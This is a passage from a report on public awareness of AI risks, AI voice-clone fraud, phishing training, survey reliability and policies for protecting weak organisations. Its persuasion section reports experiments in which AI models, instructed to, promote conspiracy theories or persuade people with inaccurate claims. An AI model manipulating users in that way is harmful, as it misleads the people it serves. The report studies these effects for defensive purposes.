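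Training in AI's risks may also not cover fraud. An employer might teach staff not to paste customer records into a chatbot but not mention cloned voices. Even on data sharing, 43% of people who used AI at work told the Alliance that their employer hadn't clearly explained what was allowed.

Some people don't know whether they use AI. When Pew asked Americans whether they ever read the AI summaries at the top of search results, 60% said yes and 10% weren't sure.

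### How worried are people?

Most Americans think AI is developing too quickly. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, describes a poll of 2,140 US adults that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC ran from 24 to 28 September. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64% answered "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow".

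Pew had asked a similar question in February but offered "not sure" as an answer, which 16% chose. The share who thought AI was advancing too quickly was almost the same, at 63%, but only 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it too slow. The majority view seems firm, while some people who appear content with the pace may have no opinion.

Wording has a similar effect on more general questions. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys that recruited people at random. In June 2026, Pew asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made people more excited or more concerned. Pew found that 9% were more excited, 52% were more concerned, and 37% chose a middle answer. In a Quinnipiac University poll that March, 34% expected AI to do more good and 55% more harm. The positive share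 varies from 9% to 34%, probably largely because many people choose a middle answer when they can. Negative views were more common than positive ones in all five surveys.

Quinnipiac also asked in September, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of the Americans who answered, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That may be right, but the question introduced the idea, and some respondents may never have thought about it before the call.

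Surveys in other countries give a more mixed picture:

- Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found that excitement and nervousness were nearly equal across 32 countries, and that the same people often felt both. In Britain, 62% said products and services using AI made them nervous, against an average of 50%, and only 29% were excited, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*.
- Gallup and Microsoft surveyed 37 countries. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of them.
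- In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, people were on balance more concerned than excited.

Pew and Gallup surveyed different countries and asked different questions, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other. Pew's 2026 survey found concern especially widespread in high-income countries. Similarly, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that in Gallup's survey, people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future.

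Awareness and worry tend to go together across countries, but they haven't risen together over time in the United States. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) shows that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in summer 2023 and again in June 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share who had heard a lot about AI rose from 33% to 48%. Americans who had heard a lot were about as likely as those who had heard a little to expect AI to harm society (39% and 41%). They were more likely to expect it to help (20% and 13%) and half as likely to be unsure.

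### Why worry isn't preparedness

Much of this concern is about jobs and control of AI rather than fraud or hacking. In Pew's June survey, 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. About eight in ten told AP-NORC that it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. These worries may change how people vote, but people can do little about either problem at home, and someone who fears for their job may never have thought about cloned voices.

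Worry about security is more relevant. In February, 71% of Americans told Pew that AI would make their personal information less secure, and in the Alliance's 2026 survey 58% of US adults worried about becoming a victim of cybercrime. But even people who worry about security may not act on it. *Oh, Behave! The Cybersecurity Attitudes and Behaviors Report 2021-2025*, from CybSafe, shows that over those five years the share of people who always install software updates as soon as they can get them fell from 44% to 31%, and the share who always check messages for signs of phishing fell from 51% to 36%. People's confidence that they could spot a scam held steady.

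Worry may discourage people from protecting themselves if they come to think nothing works. Lisa Plaggemier, who runs the National Cybersecurity Alliance, said in March 2026 that its surveys showed a significant increase in fatalism about losing money and data. According to CybSafe, 45% of people in the 2025 survey found staying secure confusing, up from 36% a year earlier.

People can also be prepared without being worried. Someone who always calls their bank back on the number printed on their card has some protection against AI-assisted fraud, even if they have never heard of it.

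### Do people know the particular threats?

When Pew asked Americans in February to name, in their own words, the first type of AI that came to mind, only 1% mentioned scams, fraud or impersonation. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, and 8% mentioned robots or science fiction.

People are much more likely to recognise the danger when somebody describes it to them. In CybSafe's *The Annual Cybersecurity Attitudes and Behaviors Report 2025-2026* (2025), 65% of people thought AI would make it easier for criminals to impersonate others. The share of people who know about the danger is probably between 1% and 65%, because someone who knows about voice cloning may still think of ChatGPT first, and someone who agrees that AI helps impersonators may not realise that a phone call from a relative could be fake.

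Researchers could test awareness better by giving people a list of tasks, including some that AI can't do, and asking which ones it can do now. Respondents who ticked everything would then look credulous rather than well informed. The test would still measure only what people know, not whether they would remember it during a frightening call.

Researchers also ask people whether they have encountered AI-enabled harms. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, found that the UK public reports high exposure to harms generated by AI. These answers depend on people noticing that AI was involved, which is difficult when a fake is made to pass as real.

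The same problem affects CybSafe's finding that 42% of people who answered a deepfake call, meaning one with an AI-generated voice or face, suffered a loss. Suppose 100 people answer such calls and 30 lose money. Of those 30, 25 later learn from the real relative or the police that the voice was fake. Of the 70 who lose nothing, perhaps because they were too busy to help, only 35 find out. A survey would then find that 25 of the 60 people who knew their call was fake had lost money, or 42%, when the true rate was 30%. If many victims never found out, the survey figure could instead be too low.

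### Do they know what to do?

Many people know about basic protections but don't use them. *Oh, Behave! The Annual Cybersecurity Attitudes and Behaviors Report 2026-2027* (Dobrontei, 2026) calls this the "knowing-doing gap". In the survey, 14% of people knew how to use multi-factor login but didn't, and another 7% had stopped using it. On a separate question, 21% knew how to create strong passwords but didn't, and 20% knew how to install the latest updates but didn't.

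The gap between awareness and use looks bigger over a longer period, though some of the figures are questionable. CybSafe's five-year report shows awareness of multi-factor login rising from 52% to 77% between 2021 and 2025, while regular use fell from 94% in 2022 to 53% in 2025. It seems unlikely that so many people switched it off while more services were requiring it. The earlier figure may have covered only people who had already set it up, and the later one a broader and less careful group.

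These habits protect accounts and devices, but they would not help the retired teacher, who needs to hang up and call her grandson on a number she already has.

Small business owners may overestimate how prepared they are. The National Cybersecurity Alliance's *2026 Small Business Cybersecurity Awareness & Practices Survey* (2026) covered 1,000 leaders of small and medium-sized businesses in the United States. They were more confident than ever about their security, yet more than half could not confirm that they had avoided a breach. Some may have had one, and others may not know.

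### Are the least aware people the most exposed?

Avoiding AI protects people from some threats but not others. Only people who use AI can leak their employer's secrets by pasting them into a chatbot. In the Alliance's 2026 survey, 32% of people who used AI at work had shared sensitive company information with an AI tool without their employer knowing. Older people and poorer people, who use chatbots less, are less likely to do this. But a criminal can use a cloned voice to call anyone, whether or not they use AI.

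Young people have heard the most about AI and probably face more threats online, since they tend to have more accounts and spend more time on them. CybSafe's *Oh, Behave! The Annual Cybersecurity Attitudes and Behaviors Report 2025-26* (2025) describes younger people as both the most confident and the most vulnerable. That contradicts the idea that the least aware are in the most danger, but older people might face fewer attempts and be more likely to believe each one. If a student gets ten fraudulent calls or messages a year and has a 1% chance of falling for each, her chance of falling for at least one is about 10%. A pensioner who gets four and has a 3% chance of falling for each has about an 11% chance, and may have much more money to lose.

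Heavy users of AI seem to view it less negatively than other people do. In a survey of 1,330 Americans in February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 34% of heavy users had a negative view of AI, compared with 47% of light users and 46% of non-users. Familiarity may reassure people, or people who dislike AI may use it less. Young adults, however, use AI more than older people and are also more negative about it. Gallup found in 2026 that 47% of Americans aged 18 to 29 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier. Neither survey shows who has encountered AI-enabled fraud.

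### How far can these surveys be trusted?

Even in the best surveys, only a small share of the people approached respond. In Pew's February survey, 87% of the panel members contacted responded. But only 12% of people had responded when Pew first recruited the panel, 74% of those agreed to join, and 40% of those who joined were still active. Multiplying the four rates gives an overall response rate of 3%. Pew adjusts its results to match the population on age, education, internet use and other characteristics, but this can't correct for everything. For example, people who distrust strangers asking questions may be harder to recruit, and they may also be harder to defraud than the people who take part.

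Online surveys can miss people who are offline, who have probably heard less about AI. Pew interviewed 189 of its 5,119 respondents by telephone. The third wave of Britain's tracker of public attitudes to data and AI similarly added 200 interviews with digitally excluded adults to a main sample of 4,000, according to Government Transformation's *CDEI says public have mixed feelings about data and AI*. A newer survey by Britain's science and technology department, DSIT, offers a paper questionnaire. Two hundred interviews are enough to show that offline people differ from others, but too few to compare smaller groups, such as rural and urban pensioners who are offline.

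A worse problem with online panels that anyone can join is that some people click through the questions just to get the reward. Roser cites one such poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3%. If careless respondents caused that gap, they could also make a little-known scam look familiar to a fifth of the public in this kind of poll.

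People also tend to give answers that make them look good. Someone who never updates their phone may say they usually do, and an employee may not admit to sharing company secrets, so 32% could well be too low. People also rate their own knowledge by different standards. A 25-year-old who reads about AI every week might answer "a little" because her friends know more, while her grandfather answers "a lot" after watching two documentaries.

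Finally, surveys about AI go out of date quickly. Until 2026, Pew introduced its awareness question by explaining that AI learns tasks humans usually do, such as recognising speech or pictures. It then dropped the explanation, which makes comparisons with earlier years slightly less certain. The fourth wave of the British tracker, DSIT's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), came out nearly two years before the surge in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026. *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Fenton, Bellamy and Radukic, 2026) came out in January 2026, but its survey comes from a project that ran from November 2023 to March 2025. People's knowledge can go out of date just as fast. Someone who learned in 2023 to spot fake pictures by counting the fingers may still feel well informed, although newer fakes usually have the right number.

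## Does knowing about AI or using it protect people from deception?

Suppose the retired teacher gets a call in her grandson's voice, begging for bail money. She might hear that the voice is artificial, distrust any urgent request for money no matter who seems to be calling, or hang up and call her grandson on the number she already has. Researchers have often tested how well people spot fakes and whether training makes them more suspicious, but there is very little experimental evidence on calling back.

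### Can people recognise AI-made content?

In most experiments, people identify AI voices better than chance, but not reliably. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a large 2023 online experiment in which listeners spotted fakes about 73% of the time, in both English and Mandarin. Hearing examples of fakes beforehand helped only slightly. In a 2025 experiment with clones from a commercial system, listeners correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time. They also judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time, which is closer to the mistake the teacher has to avoid.

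Technical knowledge doesn't seem to help people detect voice deepfakes. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reviews earlier studies, many of which found that people were 60% to 80% accurate. People did better in their native language, and training could help, but an education in computing made no difference.

People also tend to be too confident that they can spot fakes. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 people the openings of 16 scam calls, half in AI voices and half read by humans. Listeners were right 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing, and were often fairly confident when they were wrong. They listened for pauses, filler words and emotion, all of which AI voices can now imitate. With so few listeners and only four voices, the exact score is unreliable, but earlier research also found that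 people overestimate their ability to spot manipulated media.

AI-generated images and text may be even harder to detect than AI-generated voices. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 56 studies, Diel and colleagues found that people's average accuracy was about 62% for audio, 57% for video, 53% for images and 52% for text. None of these averages was reliably better than the 50% expected from guessing, and the meta-analysis concludes that human detection is too inconsistent to rely on.

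A listener who is right 60% of the time will also suspect many real people. Suppose the teacher gets 200 calls from relatives in a year, one of them fake, and correctly identifies 60% of both real and fake voices. She has a 60% chance of catching the fake but will wrongly suspect about 80 of the 199 genuine calls. In the scam-call experiment, most listeners likewise thought five of the eight human recordings were AI.

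Listeners also can't tell whether a call is a scam just by recognising an AI voice. All 16 clips in that experiment were scams, including those read by humans, and a genuine clinic might use an AI voice to confirm an appointment.

### Does training make people more suspicious?

Someone who distrusts unexpected requests doesn't need to know whether AI produced them. The best evidence on whether training can create this habit comes from employers who send their own staff fake phishing emails.

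*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed a randomised trial of 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health. Over eight months in 2023, each employee received one simulated phishing email a month. Those who clicked the link saw one of four kinds of training page or, in the control group, an error message. On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. Averaged across the trial's ten emails, that means about 120 clicks per 1,000 emails instead of 138.

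The table shows the results for five of the emails. The last column gives the lowest and highest rates among the four trained groups.

| Subject of the email | Clicked, without training | Clicked, with training |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5% to 2.4% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3% to 9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
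| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |

The choice of email made far more difference than the training. By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once, up from 9.7% after the first month. An attacker who keeps trying can therefore expect to fool many people who ignored earlier attempts.

The effect was small partly because only people who clicked saw any training, typically about a tenth of staff each month. More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and staff formally completed fewer than a quarter. Those who finished an interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but people who finish training may be more careful to begin with. The organisation's compulsory annual course showed no benefit either. Employees who had taken it in the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue.

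Other studies disagree about whether this kind of training helps at all:

- *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) gave half of a company's participants a voluntary training page after they clicked. Of those who went on to click on two or more emails, 801 were in the training group and 647 in the control group.
- *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) found that training could make employees overconfident. Ho and colleagues describe a follow-up by the same research team in which training helped slightly, but no more than an email warning of consequences for failing again. The benefit may have come from the reminder.
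- *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports that employees became 52% less susceptible within six to eight months of continuous training. Some of the improvement may have other causes, since many staff were away in summer and ignored their emails or opened them late. If the later emails were also less tempting, that alone could have produced a large fall.

Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, help explain why training and clicking are hard to separate. They followed 19,341 university employees through 17 simulated phishing campaigns. People who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of that gap came from lasting differences between people, such as their jobs or technical skills. But clicking and then seeing the training page seemed to raise the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.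 Hydari and colleagues suggest that a mistake without consequences can embolden people. Training pages that appealed to emotion or urged staff to report suspicious emails largely removed the effect.

Warnings about fraud have had better results with people at high risk. *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* (Scheibe, Notthoff and colleagues, 2014) addressed telephone fraud against older consumers by testing warnings on people who had already been victims. A researcher who had worked in telemarketing called them with a mock scam two or four weeks after a warning. Fewer people clearly accepted the offer if they had received a warning, even one about a different scam. A warning about the same scam produced more outright refusals, but its effect faded over time, while the effect of a warning about a different scam did not. The experiment took place long before criminals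 could cheaply clone a relative's voice.

Training could also make people ignore genuine messages. The San Diego trial can't show whether it did, because it counted only clicks on fake ones. A nurse who deletes every email about building evacuations would pass the test but could miss a genuine evacuation notice.

### Calling back

*The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) argues that a familiar voice is no longer good evidence of who is speaking. It cites an energy company that lost €220,000 in 2019 after criminals imitated an executive's voice. Calling back on a known number should protect people even from a perfect imitation, because the criminal doesn't control the real person's phone.

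No good measurement seems to exist of how often frightened people call back, or how much money it saves them. A criminal can also prepare for a callback, for example by saying that the police have taken the grandson's phone. If the grandson doesn't answer, the teacher needs someone else to call, such as his parents.

Calling back does little against investment and romance scams, because the scammer never pretended to be someone the victim knows. The victim could still ask a regulator whether an investment firm is licensed, but has to doubt the firm enough to ask.

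### Who loses money, and how much of it is due to AI?

Americans reported losing a record $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, up from $12.5 billion in 2024, according to Federal Trade Commission (FTC) figures published by AARP, an organisation for people aged 50 and over. The true total is higher because many victims never report their losses.

Older people usually lose more when they are defrauded. In 2024, the median reported loss was $417 for people in their 20s and $1,000 for people in their 70s, AARP reports. For people aged 80 and over, it was more than $1,600, according to an FTC release reposted by Compliance Alliance.

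But older adults were less likely than younger ones to report losing money at all. The FTC suggests they may be better at avoiding losses, or more willing to report scams that failed. So age doesn't simply make people easier to fool, although older adults were much more likely to report losing money to some kinds of fraud, including romance and tech support scams.

The FTC (2025) reports that fraud losses among people aged 60 and over rose from about $600 million in 2020 to $2.4 billion in 2024, largely because of a small number of reported losses of more than $100,000 each. Many of these involved investments, romance or impersonation.

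These totals don't show how much of the money was stolen with the help of AI. A chatbot or a person might have written the messages in a romance scam, and the victim usually can't tell which. Criminals ran all these kinds of fraud before they had modern AI, so the whole increase can't be attributed to it. But counting only cases with an obvious deepfake would miss those in which AI translated a message or chose whom to send it to.

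### Does it help to know that an AI is trying to persuade you?

AI can be very persuasive even when it makes things up. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models and human persuaders discussed British policy issues with members of the public. Elite debaters, who had researched the issues and could earn bonuses, shifted people's views by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more.

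AI's advantage over the debaters seemed to come from how much information it could supply. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and it did no better than the debaters when the researchers limited its messages to human length and speed. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Whether people felt their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false, so being generally alert to lying would probably not have helped them much.

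Knowing about the topic may have helped a little. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about it and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

In a fundraising experiment, people gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity after AI tried to persuade them than after an unrelated conversation. Professional fundraisers increased donations by less than 7 pence. When the researchers offered people a new choice about four and a half months later, AI's effect on donations had disappeared. Its effect on political views fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 within five to ten months. These declines are fairly reassuring about politics but not about fraud, since a criminal only needs the victim to stay persuaded until the money has gone.

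Telling people that AI wrote a message doesn't seem to protect them from being persuaded by it. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans. The messages shifted their views by almost 10 points, and labelling a message as written by AI or by a human expert made no difference, even though most people believed the label.

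Warning people that AI may be used to persuade them works better. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that someone can instruct a chatbot to persuade them and that it may present only one side. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, people who got the warning changed their views about 48% less, a difference of about two points on a 100-point scale. Also telling them which side the chatbot would take made no clear difference. The warning didn't significantly reduce trust in AI generally, but the researchers didn't test whether it also made people reject accurate information.

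The timing of that warning was ideal, because people read it just before the conversation and reported their views right after. The teacher might have read a similar warning months before the call.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied people who received no such warning. For eight weeks, a chatbot covertly argued against some participants' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. This shifted their answers by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted other participants' answers by 21 points.

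Open persuasion therefore worked much better than hidden persuasion, the opposite of what one would expect if noticing persuasion were enough to resist it. But the open persuasion was also more concentrated, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of awareness. The researchers conclude that AI poses less of a danger to democracy than survey experiments imply, because a chatbot can't force its users into a concentrated, openly persuasive conversation. Criminals can't force anyone to stay on the phone either, but they can call thousands of people and need only a few to listen.

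### Can a person's own AI protect them?

Someone who receives a suspicious message can paste it into a chatbot and ask whether it is a scam. *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 2,742 real messages and posts. The models had to label each one a scam, clean or uncertain. The best two were right 64% and 65% of the time, while labeling everything a scam would have been right 47% of the time.

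This probably underestimates how useful an assistant would be now. The models date from about 2024, and current ones are much more capable. The test also marked models wrong for calling an uncertain message a scam, which would often be a sensible error for a cautious user. Several of the researchers work for a security company, but they found that the models had clear limits. For example, a model may not be able to identify a scam from a message's wording without details such as the sender's address.

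Another kind of tool predicts what a scammer will write next, so that the user can compare the prediction with the real reply. In a small test, *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason* (2025) found that its model successfully imitated the scammer in 14 of 16 scam conversations. Participants rated how useful the tool was, but those ratings don't show whether it would stop them from sending money.

Both tools help only if the user is suspicious enough to consult them. The teacher is unlikely to open a chatbot during a call from someone she believes is her grandson. A wrong answer could also make her less careful, as it did for security analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial when the AI labeled a malicious email safe.

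A chatbot can also mislead its own user. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory. People whose chatbot promoted the theory found the chatbot more informative than did those whose chatbot argued against it, and came away trusting AI more.

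A later correction reversed the harm. Instructing the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. A user's safety may therefore depend more on how the developer has trained and instructed the assistant than on the user's experience with AI.

### When one person's AI is weaker than another's

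People may also lose out without being deceived if a stronger AI negotiates against theirs. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. In two of the four versions of the market, each employee was randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

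The stronger model earned $2.68 more on average when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences are fairly large compared with the median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively did not significantly change the prices it got.

Participants didn't notice the disadvantage. They rated deals by the two models almost identically, with averages of 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where the middle meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one version of the market and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily arise by chance.

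These were employees of an AI company, so they probably knew far more about AI than most people. But they were trading inexpensive items with colleagues and may not have examined the prices closely. Someone selling a house would have more reason to check, and could compare the offer with recent sales nearby without knowing anything about the buyer's AI.

### How large is the protection, and how long does it last?

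The effects of security training seem to fade quickly. In research reviewed by Ho and colleagues, people scored higher on security quizzes right after training, but four or five months later they scored no better than they had before it. In another study, the benefit of a single session disappeared after one month. The table compares security training with the other kinds of knowledge that researchers have tested.

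| What people learn | Measured protection | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| What fake voices sound like | Slightly better detection | Unclear |
| That AI wrote a political message | None | Not applicable |
| That a chatbot may be trying to persuade them | About half as much change in political views | Measured only straight after the conversation |
| How to recognise phishing, from a page shown after a mistake | 1.7 percentage points fewer clicks | Average over an eight-month trial with repeated training |
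| That telephone fraudsters may call | Fewer people accept a mock scam | At least two to four weeks |
| To call back on a known number | No good measurement | Unknown |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because resisting a political argument is different from refusing to send money. The largest effect also comes from the experiment with the shortest delay between warning and test. A fairer comparison would give people the same warning either during a mock scam call or a month before it, and count how many in each group agreed to pay. It should also include genuine calls, to measure how many people hang up on a relative who really needs help.

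## How could protection reach those who adopt late or never?

A rural hospital that will never be good at using AI could still get protection in four ways. Somebody could help its staff use defensive tools. A government agency could defend it from outside. Its suppliers could sell it products that need less defending. AI developers and governments could keep strong attack tools away from criminals for longer.

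| Strategy | Who must act | Main cost | Who may still miss out | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help weak organisations adopt | Governments, AI developers and the organisations themselves | Engineers and continuing support at each site | Organisations nobody treats as a priority | Research projects and pilots, with few measured results |
| Defend them centrally | A national agency | Building and running the system | Organisations that don't connect to it | Short trials in British government |
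| Make products safe by default | Suppliers, lawmakers and insurers | Development and compliance, partly passed on to buyers | Owners of old or custom systems | Good for some default settings, thin for liability |
| Slow attackers' access | AI developers and governments | Defenders and ordinary users wait too | Anyone who can't use the extra time | Estimates of a lead of several months |

### Helping weak organisations adopt

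Ee and Kraprayoon model their programme on Operation Warp Speed, the US government's effort to develop and distribute COVID-19 vaccines quickly. They doubt the market will help weak organisations soon enough. Security companies have little reason to build products for a small, scattered group of customers, and AI developers don't know how to fix a water plant's defences. Governments would therefore have to organise three kinds of work.

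**Triage** means deciding whom to help first. One approach is to improve the tools of cloud companies and managed security firms, which already serve many customers. Another is to prioritize sectors where failure would have serious consequences, starting with energy, water, transport and communications. Ee and Kraprayoon would also consider how long a service takes to recover, since a well-protected power grid might be back within hours while a damaged water plant could take days.

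**Translation** means turning a model into a tool that works in a particular place. National laboratories could supply "digital twins", software copies of the systems that run physical equipment, so that a mistake during testing wouldn't cut off anyone's water. Operators would then try the tool and report problems, keeping control of important decisions until it had proved reliable. Governments could pay for this work directly. They could also give companies a reason to build these tools by promising to buy ones that meet a set standard for use on government networks.

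**Distribution** means getting the tool into use. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest embedding engineers with the operators, as the software company Palantir does with its military customers. They also mention a proposal by Kamile Lukosiute of GovAI, a research organisation, for a national service programme that would train such engineers and steer them to organisations that can't afford to hire them.

An embedded engineer can do things that a software licence can't, such as finding out which manager has to approve downtime. But the cost grows with every site. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year and looks after five hospitals, covering 1,000 hospitals takes 200 engineers and $40 million a year. The hospitals would also need somebody to take over when the engineers left.

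Ee and Kraprayoon's main example of translation is UPGRADE, a research programme on hospital security. ARPA-H, the US government agency that runs it, announced at the programme's launch in 2024 that it would invest more than $50 million. According to MeriTalk, the programme aims to find flaws in hospital devices and install patches automatically and safely within days. Hodson (2026) reports in *Siemens Healthineers Receives ARPA-H Contract to Boost Cyber Resilience in Healthcare Devices* that critical updates to hospital equipment currently take an average of 491 days.

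Hodson describes one of the projects, SHIELD, which has $6.9 million for its first phase. Siemens Healthineers and its partners plan to use a large set of medical records to simulate how patients, staff and machines interact in a hospital. The simulation would recommend which flaws to fix first, when to fix them, and which staff or equipment could fill in meanwhile. This could shorten the wait for a convenient time to patch. It would probably help most in hospitals with several scanners, because a hospital with only one has no other scanner for its patients during the patch.

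So far, UPGRADE has produced only research results. Galois, a research company, held a hackathon with nine other teams to combine their tools and try them on problems based on real hospitals. Nobody seems to have published measurements showing that a working hospital now patches faster. The programme is a reasonable test of whether translation can work, but it hasn't yet shown that it does.

Training costs less and can start sooner. Kelly's *BT teams up with tech industry big hitters in UK cyber resilience* (2026) reports that BT and several technology companies launched a scheme in November 2026 to teach small British businesses how to respond to cyber threats. But small business owners still have to find time for the training.

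### Defending them centrally

Britain's planned Cyber Shield would handle more of an organisation's cyber defence for it. The director of GCHQ said in May 2026 that it should be operational within five years. It would cover energy, water, health care, transport and finance, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*.

Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* describes further details of the design, which the NCSC published in July. "Red" AI agents would look for weaknesses as an attacker does, and "blue" agents would contain or repair them. If a red agent found a flaw in a hospital's login server, for example, a blue agent could block the vulnerable connection, within limits that the hospital, the government or a regulator had set, and warn the agents protecting other hospitals.

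The plan also includes scanning important internet addresses and blocking known malicious websites nationwide. A hospital could benefit from a national block without doing anything, but to have its own servers repaired, it would have to let the agents in and trust them to make changes.

In October the government committed £60 million to Cyber Shield, including a £25 million fund for British AI and security companies, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Another £70 million will fund a new centre that uses AI to look for flaws across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, points out that the announcement gave no date for deploying the tools and no explanation of how far they would act without human oversight. So as of December 2026, Cyber Shield has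 funding and a design, but hospitals can't yet join it.

A smaller government trial offers some evidence that central help can work. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, describes how teams from nine government organisations spent a month using frontier models to search the government's published code. They found 407 weaknesses and spent £13,000 on the models, or about £32 per finding, not counting staff time. One flaw let any outsider run code on a government system by posting a specially written comment on a proposed software change. An attacker could have used it to steal access keys and tamper with the software behind an important public service.

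The teams fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited them. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that this pilot and another have helped identify and fix more than 1,000 potential flaws. The Coordination Centre also found that many models performed about equally well when people divided the task sensibly, so a central team might not always need the most expensive one.

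These conditions were favourable because the code was already public and each organisation had people who could check a finding and send it for repair. A district council that rents its housing software from a small supplier may have neither the code nor a programmer. The Coordination Centre plans to try closed code next, which should better show how much a central team can do for a council.

Security practitioners doubt that Cyber Shield can work at the promised speed. Michael Adjej of the security company Illumio told Computer Weekly that old systems and slow patching would hold it back, and that public bodies might struggle to pay for AI on this scale. Kevin Marriott of the training company Immersive asked who would act on the findings. Michael Jepson, who runs authorised break-in tests at CybaVerse, often finds weak passwords and badly configured systems, and argued that an AI agent wouldn't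 flag many of the failures that let attackers in.

Jepson's objection is strongest if the agents only read code, because a red agent that tries to break in would presumably try weak passwords too. The other two doubts are harder to answer. The NCSC itself expects "significant delivery challenges", and Galbraith (2026), in *UK's £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem*, thinks success depends on execution as well as technology.

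Central defence can spread mistakes, too. Ee and Kraprayoon cite the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted airports around the world in 2024. A national agent that wrongly blocked a connection used by every hospital could do similar damage, so such an agent would need a quick way to undo its changes.

### Making products safe by default

Suppose a flaw in remote-access software will cost the maker's 2,000 customers an average of $500 each, or $1 million in all. Fixing the flaw would cost the maker $300,000, while leaving it in would cost the maker only $100,000 in lost business. The maker saves money by leaving it in, although its customers lose far more than the fix would cost.

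Supplier liability would give the maker a financial reason to remove the flaw. If customers could recover half their losses, the flaw would cost the maker $600,000, which is more than the cost of removing it. Software contracts usually exclude or limit such claims. The European Union changed its product liability law in 2024 so that people can claim for damage from defective software without proving negligence. But only individuals can claim, so the law wouldn't compensate a hospital that lost its records.

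Liability also requires someone to establish what caused the loss. The maker might argue that the attacker used a stolen password, or that the hospital had ignored a patch for three months. Cheap AI scanning could strengthen the customer's case, because it is harder for a maker to argue that failing to look for a serious flaw was reasonable if it could have found it for a few hundred pounds. However, there is little direct evidence on whether software liability reduces break-ins.

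Minimum security rules apply before anyone suffers a loss. The EU's 2024 Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of most connected products to fix security flaws and supply updates, normally for at least five years. It leaves medical devices to separate laws. Since 2023, companies seeking US approval for a new connected medical device have had to present a plan for dealing with security flaws. That will gradually improve what hospitals buy, but it does little for older equipment such as an imaging machine from 2015.

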